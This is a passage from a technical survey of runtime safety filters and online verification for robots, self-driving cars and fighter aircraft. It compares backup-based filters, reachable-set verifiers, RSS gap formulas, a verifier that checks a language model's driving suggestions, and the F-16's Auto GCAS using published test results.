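Wabersich and Zeilinger also consider models learned from data. They surround the predicted trajectory with a tube that widens with each step and contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability. They require the whole tube to satisfy the constraints, so the guarantee is probabilistic. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they point out that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail, because the machine may end up in a state from which no valid plan exists. Their remedy is a second optimisation problem that permits constraint violations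 but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works.

### The filters compared in a corridor and on a highway

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper, model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions in simulation, using the same main controller and the same backup for all three.

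In one test, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor with a recess in one side. An obstacle as wide as the corridor moved through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and restarted from the left each time it reached the far end. The backup policy drove the robot into the recess and kept it there, or held it at the goal if it had already arrived. In the other test, a car drove along an empty lane of a five-lane highway while another vehicle moved in the next lane. The backup was a lane change to an empty lane beyond it.

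| Filter | Corridor: main controller left unchanged | Corridor: goal reached | Highway: main controller left unchanged | Highway: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% of steps | Yes | 100% of steps | Yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | Yes |
| Backup barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | Yes |

In the corridor, all three filters kept the robot safe, but two of them sent it back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, then left when the filter could certify a longer drive followed by a safe end. On the highway, the other two filters made the car change lanes although nothing blocked its path straight ahead. They tested whether the backup lane change would still be possible a moment later, and the vehicle in between made that doubtful.

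The filter evaluates the main controller by whether the backup works, even when continuing without the backup would be safe. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

They also prove that, whenever both filters run a new check, gatekeeper accepts the main controller in every state where model predictive shielding does. Model predictive shielding tests only one switching time, one update from now, so as long as gatekeeper also tries that time, it will find any valid trajectory that model predictive shielding finds. The result for backup barrier functions is slightly weaker because it excludes states at the edge of the region where the barrier filter makes no change.

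These theorems compare the filters in the same state, so they don't prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole run, when the machine may reach different states under each filter. The measured percentages come from only five trials per scenario, with random starting conditions. Panagou is an author of both gatekeeper and the comparison. The measure also disadvantages barrier functions by counting a slight correction the same as a complete takeover, but that can't explain the failure to reach the goal in the corridor.

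The extra testing took little time. In the corridor, gatekeeper needed about 11 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding. Testing all switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's time to 1.3 milliseconds as well. Gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if its horizon is too short or the switching times are too far apart.

### Unsuitable backups and excessive caution

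Choosing a later moment to switch doesn't help if the backup is wrong for the situation. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated hospital, where stretchers filled a corridor and moved slightly faster than the robot could. Filters with a single backup could only send the robot back the way it came, so the stretchers caught up with it. In 100 cases, the robot reached its goal 14 times with gatekeeper, 4 times with model predictive shielding and never with backup barrier functions.

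The new filter simulates a library of policies, including some created during operation that take the robot into nearby rooms. It succeeded in 86 cases. The single-backup filters had no such policies, so the gap mainly reflects the value of a suitable backup. Having several backups was not enough, though, since one of the two other filters that had them succeeded in no cases and the other in only one. Those filters chose the backup that required the smallest immediate change, which probably kept the robot on its route until it was too late to leave it. The new filter instead chooses the policy that leaves the widest range of permitted commands.

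A backup can also become invalid because conditions change. In a second simulation, braking was a valid backup on dry road, but then the car reached black ice, where a quarter of the friction quadruples the braking distance. With braking as the only backup, gatekeeper and model predictive shielding each failed in 78 of 100 trials. The library, which also contained left and right lane changes, had no failures.

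A filter becomes more like a search as its library of escape routes grows. In a simulated warehouse, a quadrotor failed in 8 of 100 trials when it had escape routes in four directions, and in none when it had them in 64. The average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues also ran the filter in real time on a small rover moving among three walking people.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Because the policies in the library need not end in a terminal safe set, the filter generally certifies safety for only the next few seconds (7.2 seconds in the hospital), as a shield with a short horizon does.

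Even a filter that knew every state of inevitable collision could be too cautious. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a dense crowd creates so many of these states that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the planner accept a certain risk. They also allow for people reacting to the robot. A pedestrian who steps aside can make a state safe where a collision would otherwise be inevitable, but the robot's safety then depends on the pedestrian stepping aside.

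### When nobody can define a safe set

All of these filters need a description of what is safe. For a robot driving fast over rough ground, engineers may be able to simulate a rollover without being able to list the conditions that lead to one. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) replace this description with a test of whether the machine can return to a safe state. They assume that it can never recover from an unsafe state, so any new state from which it can return to a safe one must also be safe.

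Their filter, SAVMPC, simulates the proposed action and then searches for a sequence of commands that leads back to the previous state. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise, the main controller has to propose another, and after a fixed number of attempts the filter ends the run. The state reached by each accepted action serves as the safe state for the next test, so the filter needs only a safe starting state and a simulator.

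The search rarely returns to exactly the same state, so SAVMPC accepts any state within a distance δ of it. Pflueger and Everett compared its decisions with the true safety limits in 300,000 short simulated runs among obstacles, with up to 3 million decisions in total. The filter wrongly rejected about 264,000 actions with δ = 0.075 and about 28,000 with δ = 0.15. It never approved an unsafe action at either setting, but a larger δ makes such an error more likely because a state close to a safe one may itself be unsafe.

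They then used the filter during reinforcement learning, with ten training runs per method. On a cart-and-pole task that rewarded the learner for tilting the pole close to its limit, an unfiltered learner broke the limit in 77 per cent of training episodes, and a method that had to learn which actions were reversible broke it in 35 per cent. SAVMPC had no violations, and its final reward was almost the same as with a shield that knew the true limits. In a second task, steering a robot round a sinkhole, SAVMPC again had no violations, but the unfiltered learner ended with a higher reward.

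Exact reversibility would also keep a planner out of dead ends, because a goal that is reachable from the starting state is reachable from every state that has a way back to the start. But the requirement excludes harmless actions that the machine can't undo, such as a jump from a ledge with no way back up. It also fails in the traffic world. An agent that steps out of a bunker and straight back in is safe but has not returned to its earlier state, because the obstacles have moved.

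## Driving tests of online verification

A car's backup plan has to work whatever other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do next, while a quadcopter's mostly has to avoid stationary obstacles. Online verification checks each of the car's plans, as it drives, against every movement the others could make within stated limits.

### Every position another road user could occupy

The reachable set of a road user at time t contains every state it could be in at that time. The set depends on where the road user is now, how precisely the sensors have measured this, and how hard the road user can accelerate, brake and steer. The occupancy set is the area the road user could cover in any of those states.

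Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second and can speed up or slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared. After one second, it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on. After two seconds, the range is 10 to 30 metres, because the car may have braked to a stop or accelerated the whole time. After three seconds, the range is 10 to 52.5 metres.

A plan passes the check if, at every moment of the plan, the area the planning car could cover doesn't overlap any of the occupancy sets. This area includes an allowance for steering errors and sensor noise.

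The sets may be too large but never too small, because a missing position could make the verifier miss a collision. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a news release from the Technical University of Munich, researchers there use simplified models in which road users can move more freely than in reality. This speeds up the calculation and can do no harm except make the verifier too cautious.

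Assuming that other road users obey traffic rules makes the sets smaller. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that other vehicles don't reverse in their lane, don't accelerate beyond a given speed, and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the program drops that assumption only for that road user.

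### One cycle of verification

Even so, the sets soon cover most of the road, and few plans are safe over their whole length. The verifier therefore approves a short stretch of the plan followed by an emergency manoeuvre, much as gatekeeper does. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the following cycle:

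1. The planner proposes a trajectory, based on the most likely movements of other road users.
2. The verifier computes the occupancy sets.
3. It looks for the last point on the trajectory from which it can guarantee an escape.
4. From there, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all the sets and ends in a terminal safe set, for example at a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If it finds both parts, the car may follow the combined trajectory. Otherwise, the car continues on the last verified one.

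The car starts at a standstill, so it has a safe plan from the beginning. If a new plan fails the check, the car keeps following the old one, as in model predictive shielding. The old plan is still safe because it already allowed for everything other road users might legally do.

The escape can be a stop or a swerve, and the program tries braking first. In Pek and Althoff's tests, the planner assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared, sideways acceleration of up to 8, a lane change of 3.5 metres and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 13.9 metres per second, the distance the car needs in front of a stationary obstacle is

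- to stop: 13.9² / (2 × 4) + 0.3 × 13.9 ≈ 28 metres;
- to swerve: 13.9 × (√(2 × 3.5 / 8) + 0.3) ≈ 17 metres.

With a free lane alongside, the verifier can therefore let the original plan run about 11 metres closer to the obstacle.

The program plans forward and sideways motion separately so that each is a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle quickly without getting stuck on a second-best answer. As a result, the program can miss manoeuvres in which braking and steering depend closely on each other, and the car then keeps to its previous fail-safe trajectory.

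### From Pittsburgh to Munich

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated online verification in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. They predicted all possible positions of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances.

Six years later, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aimed for "legal safety" in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. A legally safe car never causes an accident while others do anything the traffic rules allow. The study used critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. According to TUM, the software looked three to six seconds ahead, and the researchers built a virtual environment from data they had collected on test drives in Munich, so the verified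 plans controlled a simulated car.

In the most demanding test, the planner ignored all other road users, but the verifier still allowed only safe trajectories. Pek's (2020) dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports the same result for planners based on machine learning. Its urban scenarios include a left turn at a junction, lane changes in dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians.

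A car that never moves would also pass such a test, so it matters how often the verifier intervened. Althoff said in the university's news release that the software did not impair driving performance. Outside experts were less convinced in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a chart in which the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London criticised the low speeds and stop-go driving, and cited an example of the car steering around a pedestrian on a walkway in case that person stepped into the road.

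### The BMW tests

Pek and Althoff then carried out 127 driving experiments with a real BMW 7-series. In one, they used a planner designed to drive dangerously. It chose random speeds, weaved from side to side, and took the car to about 10 metres per second without reacting to a foam dummy vehicle in its lane. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the car just in front of the dummy.

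In another experiment, a vehicle simulated in the car's software cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian at about 12 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared, the highest in any test. The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments. These tests show that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories. They provide weaker evidence about prediction, because the researchers chose how the dummies and simulated hazards would behave.

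To find out how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre commuter route near Munich. They treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the planner's proposal and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded, or 98.36 per cent. The percentages they give for the 101 failures correspond to these counts:

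| Cause of the failed check | Number | Was the situation really unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | No |

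The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so the failures add up to roughly 23 seconds. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Better maps and software could remove most of the false alarms, since none of them came from the basic method of considering every legal movement.

These drives do not refute McDermid's objection to the 2020 study. The human driver anticipated other people's movements and mostly had right of way, so a planner that ignores traffic would need the fail-safe trajectory far more often. The verifier also never controlled the car, and the data therefore don't include other drivers' reactions to its braking.

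### What legal safety leaves out

Legal safety determines who is to blame for a collision as well as which movements to expect. When Pek and Althoff's program plans an emergency stop, it ignores the vehicles behind in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If one of them hits the car, the guarantee still holds, because that driver broke the law.

Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex objected that this would be "cold comfort" to victims' families if the car could have avoided the collision by expecting common but illegal behaviour. The framework that drops a rule once someone has broken it partly addresses this objection. In one of its simulated tests, a pedestrian crossed at a red light and the car still avoided a collision. But the framework can respond only after the violation has begun, and by then the car may be unable to avoid a collision.

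It is impractical to assume from the start that other road users may break any traffic rule. An oncoming car two metres to the side could enter the lane in about 0.7 seconds if it accelerated sideways at 8 metres per second squared. A verifier that allowed for this could approve hardly any plans on a two-way road. Designers instead have to decide which violations are common enough to expect, and where. Pedestrians stepping into the road near a school are an obvious candidate, though Chrisley doubted that a car could recognise all the places where children are likely to be.

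### How large a gap the formula requires

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed, also holds each road user responsible only for its own conduct. It uses simple distance formulas instead of reachable sets. For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as its guaranteed minimum. The required gap is

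d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking of the car behind, and B is the maximum braking of the car ahead. The first two terms give the distance covered before braking starts. The third is the braking distance from the speed reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

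With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the car behind and 8 for the car ahead, this gives

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Minimum braking, car behind | Maximum braking, car ahead | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 59 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
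| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 15 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m |

To help the car keep up with dense traffic, an engineer can nearly halve the gap by raising the car's minimum braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, but the car must then be able to brake that hard on a wet road too. If it leaves a gap of 40 metres and brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 10 metres per second.

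Similar rules can make different assumptions about the response time. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) expresses the German safe-distance rule with a formula that leaves out acceleration during the response. This formula requires 35 metres for the same two cars.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, and for lacking a formal specification against which a program can check a trajectory. The first criticism applies in part to their own method, which relies on traffic law instead. Hekmatnejad and others addressed the second in 2019 by translating the RSS rules into a formal language. A clearer difference is that RSS works with safe distances and prescribed responses, such as braking, while reachable sets let a verifier test any trajectory, including a swerve, against all surrounding traffic at once.

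### Planning for a car behind the crest

In the BMW tests, the verifier checked a trajectory the planner had already chosen. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) moves this check into the search and applies it to road users the car can't see.

The planner builds a tree of possible trajectories, level by level, keeping only new branches that meet two conditions. The "hope" condition requires the branch to be free of collisions if visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" condition requires a fallback manoeuvre from the end of the branch that avoids every position that visible or hidden road users could reach. The planner then sorts the remaining branches into groups and keeps the lowest-cost branch in each. If no branches remain, the car executes the fallback it verified in the previous cycle.

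RTFS searches for a way to safety and can keep a state in its tree that it has not proven safe. Nyberg and co-workers test only one fallback, full braking, and delete the branch if braking fails.

They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second, with a target speed of 15. Near the crest, its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so to stop for a stationary vehicle just out of sight it must satisfy

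0.2v + v² / 10 ≤ 15

which limits its speed to about 11 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, it would need 25.5 metres. They compared three versions of the planner:

| Version | Road clear behind the crest | Stationary vehicle behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| No check for hidden vehicles | Keeps close to its target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Safety filter after planning | Brakes hard after 2 seconds, then accelerates until the filter intervenes again | Stops just in time |
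| Check inside the search | Slows down early and smoothly | Stops in time |

The filter and the search prevented the same collision, but only the search avoided emergency braking on an empty road. Without the check, nothing made the planner slow down until the filter did. The evidence is limited to one simulated lane, with perfect detection of everything in view.

### Reachable sets for a thousand plans at once

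*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reachable sets to account for uncertainty in the car's own motion. The motion is uncertain because tyres slip and sensors measure sideways speed poorly. The tests include no other traffic.

In each cycle, the planner generates about a thousand random sequences of steering and acceleration commands. An ordinary planner simulates one trajectory for each sequence, discards those that hit something, and picks the lowest-cost trajectory from the rest. Gould and co-workers instead compute a box for each moment that contains every state the car could be in under any disturbance within its limits. The planner discards a sequence if any part of a box could leave the track. Computing the edges of the boxes takes only about twice as much computation as simulating a single trajectory.

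Gould and colleagues ran each version of the planner 540 times in a simulated three-lap race. The ordinary planner crashed 141 times and the new one 26 times, a reduction of 82 per cent. They report a reduction of over 99 per cent because they exclude 25 runs in which the car started so close to the edge of the track that the planner never found a safe sequence. The new planner finished 504 races. The ordinary one finished only 44, because it usually stalled when it didn't crash. The new planner was also faster, averaging 5.5 seconds a lap compared with 6.0.

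Part of this gap arose because the ordinary planner was so sensitive to its settings. All 44 runs it finished used the highest weight on staying near the racing line and the lowest target speed. With the sets, the planner succeeded in most runs at every setting.

The hardware test used a palm-sized car at 1/28 scale, which drove more than 35 laps without a collision. Cameras around the track measured its position very precisely, and a separate computer with a graphics processor did the planning almost 60 times a second.

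Each plan covered only 0.6 seconds and did not have to end in a safe state. A car can therefore follow a verified plan into a position from which it can no longer avoid the edge of the track. LSS-LRTA\* can fail in the same way. Gould and colleagues suspect that this caused the one crash not explained by a bad starting position, and they suggest adding a backup policy. Their program also checks only the four corners of each box against the track boundary, a shortcut that the safety theorem does not cover.

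An alternative is to calculate the safe states in advance, as for a classical shield. An earlier planner of this kind drove 6 per cent faster on a simple model of the car, but the preparation took 38 hours. For the more detailed model, preparation took 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the car crashed because the stored values were too imprecise.

### Verifying a language model's suggestions

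Lin and colleagues introduced SanDRA in October 2025. It lets a large language model choose driving actions but checks them before the car carries them out. A program describes the traffic situation in words, and the model returns three ranked actions, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". SanDRA translates each action into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always or eventually. It then computes which states the car could reach while following the action and avoiding other road users. If at any point in the planning period no such state remains, SanDRA rejects the action and checks the next one. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

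In one example, a car approached a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second, and the user told it to "drive faster". The model's first option, accelerating into the right lane, failed because a vehicle ahead left the set of reachable states empty after 2.4 seconds. The second, moving right at a steady speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When Lin and co-workers added traffic rules to the check, the third option failed too, because the car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a stop.

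The check has a theoretical weakness because SanDRA can't compute the car's reachable set exactly and uses one that is slightly too large. An oversized set is cautious for other road users, but for the car itself it can contain states that no drivable trajectory reaches. A non-empty set therefore doesn't prove that the action is possible, and the guarantee depends on the separate fail-safe trajectory.

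All tests of SanDRA took place in simulation or on recorded traffic. The comparison system was DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal verification. These are the results in the most difficult highway setting, with distances averaged over successful runs only:

| System | Runs without a collision | Distance | Time steps on a fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 95 m | None available |
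| SanDRA, most likely movements | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 97% | 68 m | 25% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

Checking against all possible movements prevented every collision and reduced the distance driven only slightly. Checking only the most likely movements did not prevent every collision, and in the easiest setting 83 per cent of runs were free of collisions, compared with 93 per cent for DiLu. The traffic rules caused more braking partly because many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Each figure is based on 30 runs in ten different traffic situations, so even a version with no collisions in these runs could have a true collision rate of almost 10 per cent.

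Verification took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o, the larger of the two language models. A car at 20 metres per second travels 111 metres in 5.56 seconds. The smaller model, which ran locally, took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model's answer, so the language model adds a preference among actions but doesn't speed up the search for a safe one.

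### Checking a finished plan or restricting the search

If a verifier rejects a finished plan, the planner's work for that cycle is wasted, and the next cycle may produce much the same plan. SanDRA reduces this waste by getting three suggestions at once. SafeRTS checks safety during the search, so it can drop an unsafe branch and spend the remaining time on others.

Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory at the last possible moment, because designers usually want a safety system to interfere as late as possible. This avoids disrupting a good planner, but it leads to late, hard braking when the planner doesn't account for the check, as on the hill crest.

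Checking a finished plan takes far less computation. In the BMW experiments described above, verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds on a processor slowed to 1.2 gigahertz. The hill-crest planner can generate up to 32 × 128 = 4,096 candidate branches at each of its later levels. Nyberg and colleagues suggest ranking the branches by cost first, so the planner can skip the slow safety check for those it would discard anyway. The computation required also depends on the number of road users nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a quick, overcautious check and refine it while time remains.

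A separate verifier, like a shield or a safety filter, works with any planner. In their framework paper, Pek and colleagues argue that engineers can replace or retrain the planner without certifying the verifier again. If the check is part of the search instead, a change to the search may also affect safety. The paper's prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for tools that prove programs correct to handle. A redundant memory holds the last fail-safe trajectory in case the computer breaks down.

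A car can use both methods. The search can reject unsafe branches early, and a separate verifier can check the chosen plan before the car moves. A mistake in the search would lead to a rejected plan instead of a collision. But separate programs don't help if both receive the same wrong information. McDermid expected the planner and checker to share sensors to save money, and if the sensors miss a cyclist, both programs will treat that part of the road as empty.

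## What systems in service show

Some aircraft have carried a safety filter in everyday service since 2014. The best-known example, on the F-16 fighter, uses the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch that transfers control to the backup while recovery is still possible. Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the Boeing 777 as an example, in which an older flight controller derived from the 747's backs up a sophisticated new one.

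### When the switch has to act

The switch must allow for whatever the complex controller might do before the next check. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs 25 metres to stop if the backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car may travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It then needs 25.8 metres to stop, so the switch must take over if less than about 27.8 metres remain. Checking only once per second raises that distance to about 55 metres, which leaves the complex controller less freedom.

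In the traditional Simplex design, the backup and the switch both have to be correct. Mehmood (2021) describes Black-Box Simplex, which removes the need to trust the backup. The backup proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the system stores the last sequence that passed the check, as Pek and Althoff's verifier does. Engineers still have to trust the checking program.

### A pull-up at the last moment

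On the F-16, the pilot is the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an undamaged aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force had already tried six warning systems with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and others often ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

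Auto GCAS works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the program finds the aircraft's position on the map from satellite and inertial navigation, and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
4. If this path would meet the terrain profile plus a safety margin, the program carries out the manoeuvre.
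5. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

The predicted pull-up is a safety proof with one fixed backup manoeuvre, as in model predictive shielding, but it doesn't end in a terminal safe set, because an aircraft that has cleared one hill can still hit the next.

The height needed for a recovery varies widely. If the wings are already level and the speed stays constant, the pull-up roughly follows a circle of radius

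r = v² / 4g

because one of the five g only balances gravity. An aircraft diving at an angle θ then loses a height of r(1 − cos θ) before it levels out:

| Dive angle | Height lost at 150 m/s | Height lost at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9 m | 24 m |
| 30° | 77 m | 213 m |
| 60° | 287 m | 796 m |

Triggering the pull-up at 800 metres would cover every case in the table but would make low flying impossible. The F-22 programme still chose a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

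### Keeping false alarms rare

The designers measured how late a recovery started by the time available, meaning the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available. Air Force Magazine reports that they set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. In a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second, waiting until 0.8 seconds remain instead of 1.5 lets the pilot descend about 150 metres further.

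*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. If it stayed active after the inertial navigation failed, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, select smaller safety margins for low flying or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

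Because of this order of priorities, Auto GCAS lets the pilot continue when it can't assess the danger, whereas SafeRTS commits only to states it has proved safe. Auto GCAS's approach makes sense for a fighter, because the pilot is usually competent and an unnecessary pull-up can itself be dangerous, but it leaves the pilot unprotected whenever the system can't make that assessment.

NASA slides from 2009 report 22 years of development on a test F-16, with more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight and over 40 evaluation pilots. Engineers later reduced nuisance activations further by adjusting the predicted trajectories, the recoveries and the altitude margins, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

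### How much a recorded save proves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither page dates its count.

The best-documented save took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, it would have covered the remaining distance in about three seconds, so a crash was very likely without the system.

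Other things besides Auto GCAS helped. A cockpit warning had sounded, the instructor was shouting over the radio, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system did. Space Daily adds that the recovery began unusually high because the program assumed that the engine would stay at full afterburner and the pilot would remain unconscious. The second assumption was too pessimistic. That did no harm here, but in other situations it could cause an unnecessary pull-up.

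In December 2025, an F-16V pilot in Taiwan recovered from a similar dive without Auto GCAS, which Taiwan had not yet fitted to its F-16s. The pilot lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) reports, but the pilot woke after repeated calls from a wingman and flew home. Had the system been fitted and intervened, the flight might have counted as a save, so the published counts may include some pilots who would have recovered anyway.

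The counts also don't show how often the system failed. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this type. If so, it could prevent about 0.98 × 0.75 ≈ 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths. Testing this in service would require crash rates per flight hour for similar aircraft with and without the system. The earlier warning systems failed that kind of test, although pilots could presumably have named occasions when a warning helped.

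AFRL reports that Auto GCAS has been on the F-35 since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. After another Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor cautioned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS. NOWnews quotes him as saying that the system takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

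Even when it works, Auto GCAS accounts only for the ground. Its pull-up could take the aircraft into the path of another, so the Air Force developed a second system to prevent mid-air collisions. According to Air Force Magazine, that system chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates the recovery with the other aircraft by data link. Engineers then had to combine the two systems so that neither would cause the accident the other was meant to prevent.

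### Light aircraft and a standard for civil aviation

Low false-alarm rates in one kind of flying don't necessarily carry over to others. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a NASA system tuned for light aircraft. In over 60,000 simulated situations, the system prevented 98.5 per cent of ground collisions and failed in roughly 900 cases. The researchers then replayed more than 8,000 recorded flights to find out when it would have intervened. In over 30 per cent of the flights, it would have activated unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports.

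Practice landings and emergency-landing training caused some of these activations, since both bring an aircraft close to the ground on purpose. Errors in the recorded altitudes caused others, so the true rate may be lower. But if fighter pilots would switch off a system after one false pull-up, private pilots are unlikely to accept a false pull-up on every third flight. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system protects very well but needs more tuning.

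Civil aviation now has a standard for designs of this kind, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the safety mechanism into four parts:

- an input manager, which handles incoming data;
- a safety monitor, which watches for an approaching violation;
- a switch;
- a recovery function.

The standard's first two worked examples are ground collision avoidance and an autopilot based on machine learning. It was designed with unmanned aircraft in mind, but a person can also fill the role of the complex controller or the recovery function. Manufacturers can use software they could not certify by traditional methods, and update it later with fewer changes to the approval. The safety mechanism must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

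Flight experience alone could hardly replace that assessment. For the most serious failures, commercial aviation rules require a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. To demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would need to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Simplex reduces the problem by concentrating the proof on a small part of the software, but the standard is not evidence that any particular monitor or recovery works.

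### A learned driver with a classical backup

The chip company NVIDIA sells driving software, DRIVE AV, with a similar division of labour. According to NVIDIA, it uses an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, alongside a separate safety system built with classical methods. The first car to use DRIVE AV is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it provides level 2 assistance, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

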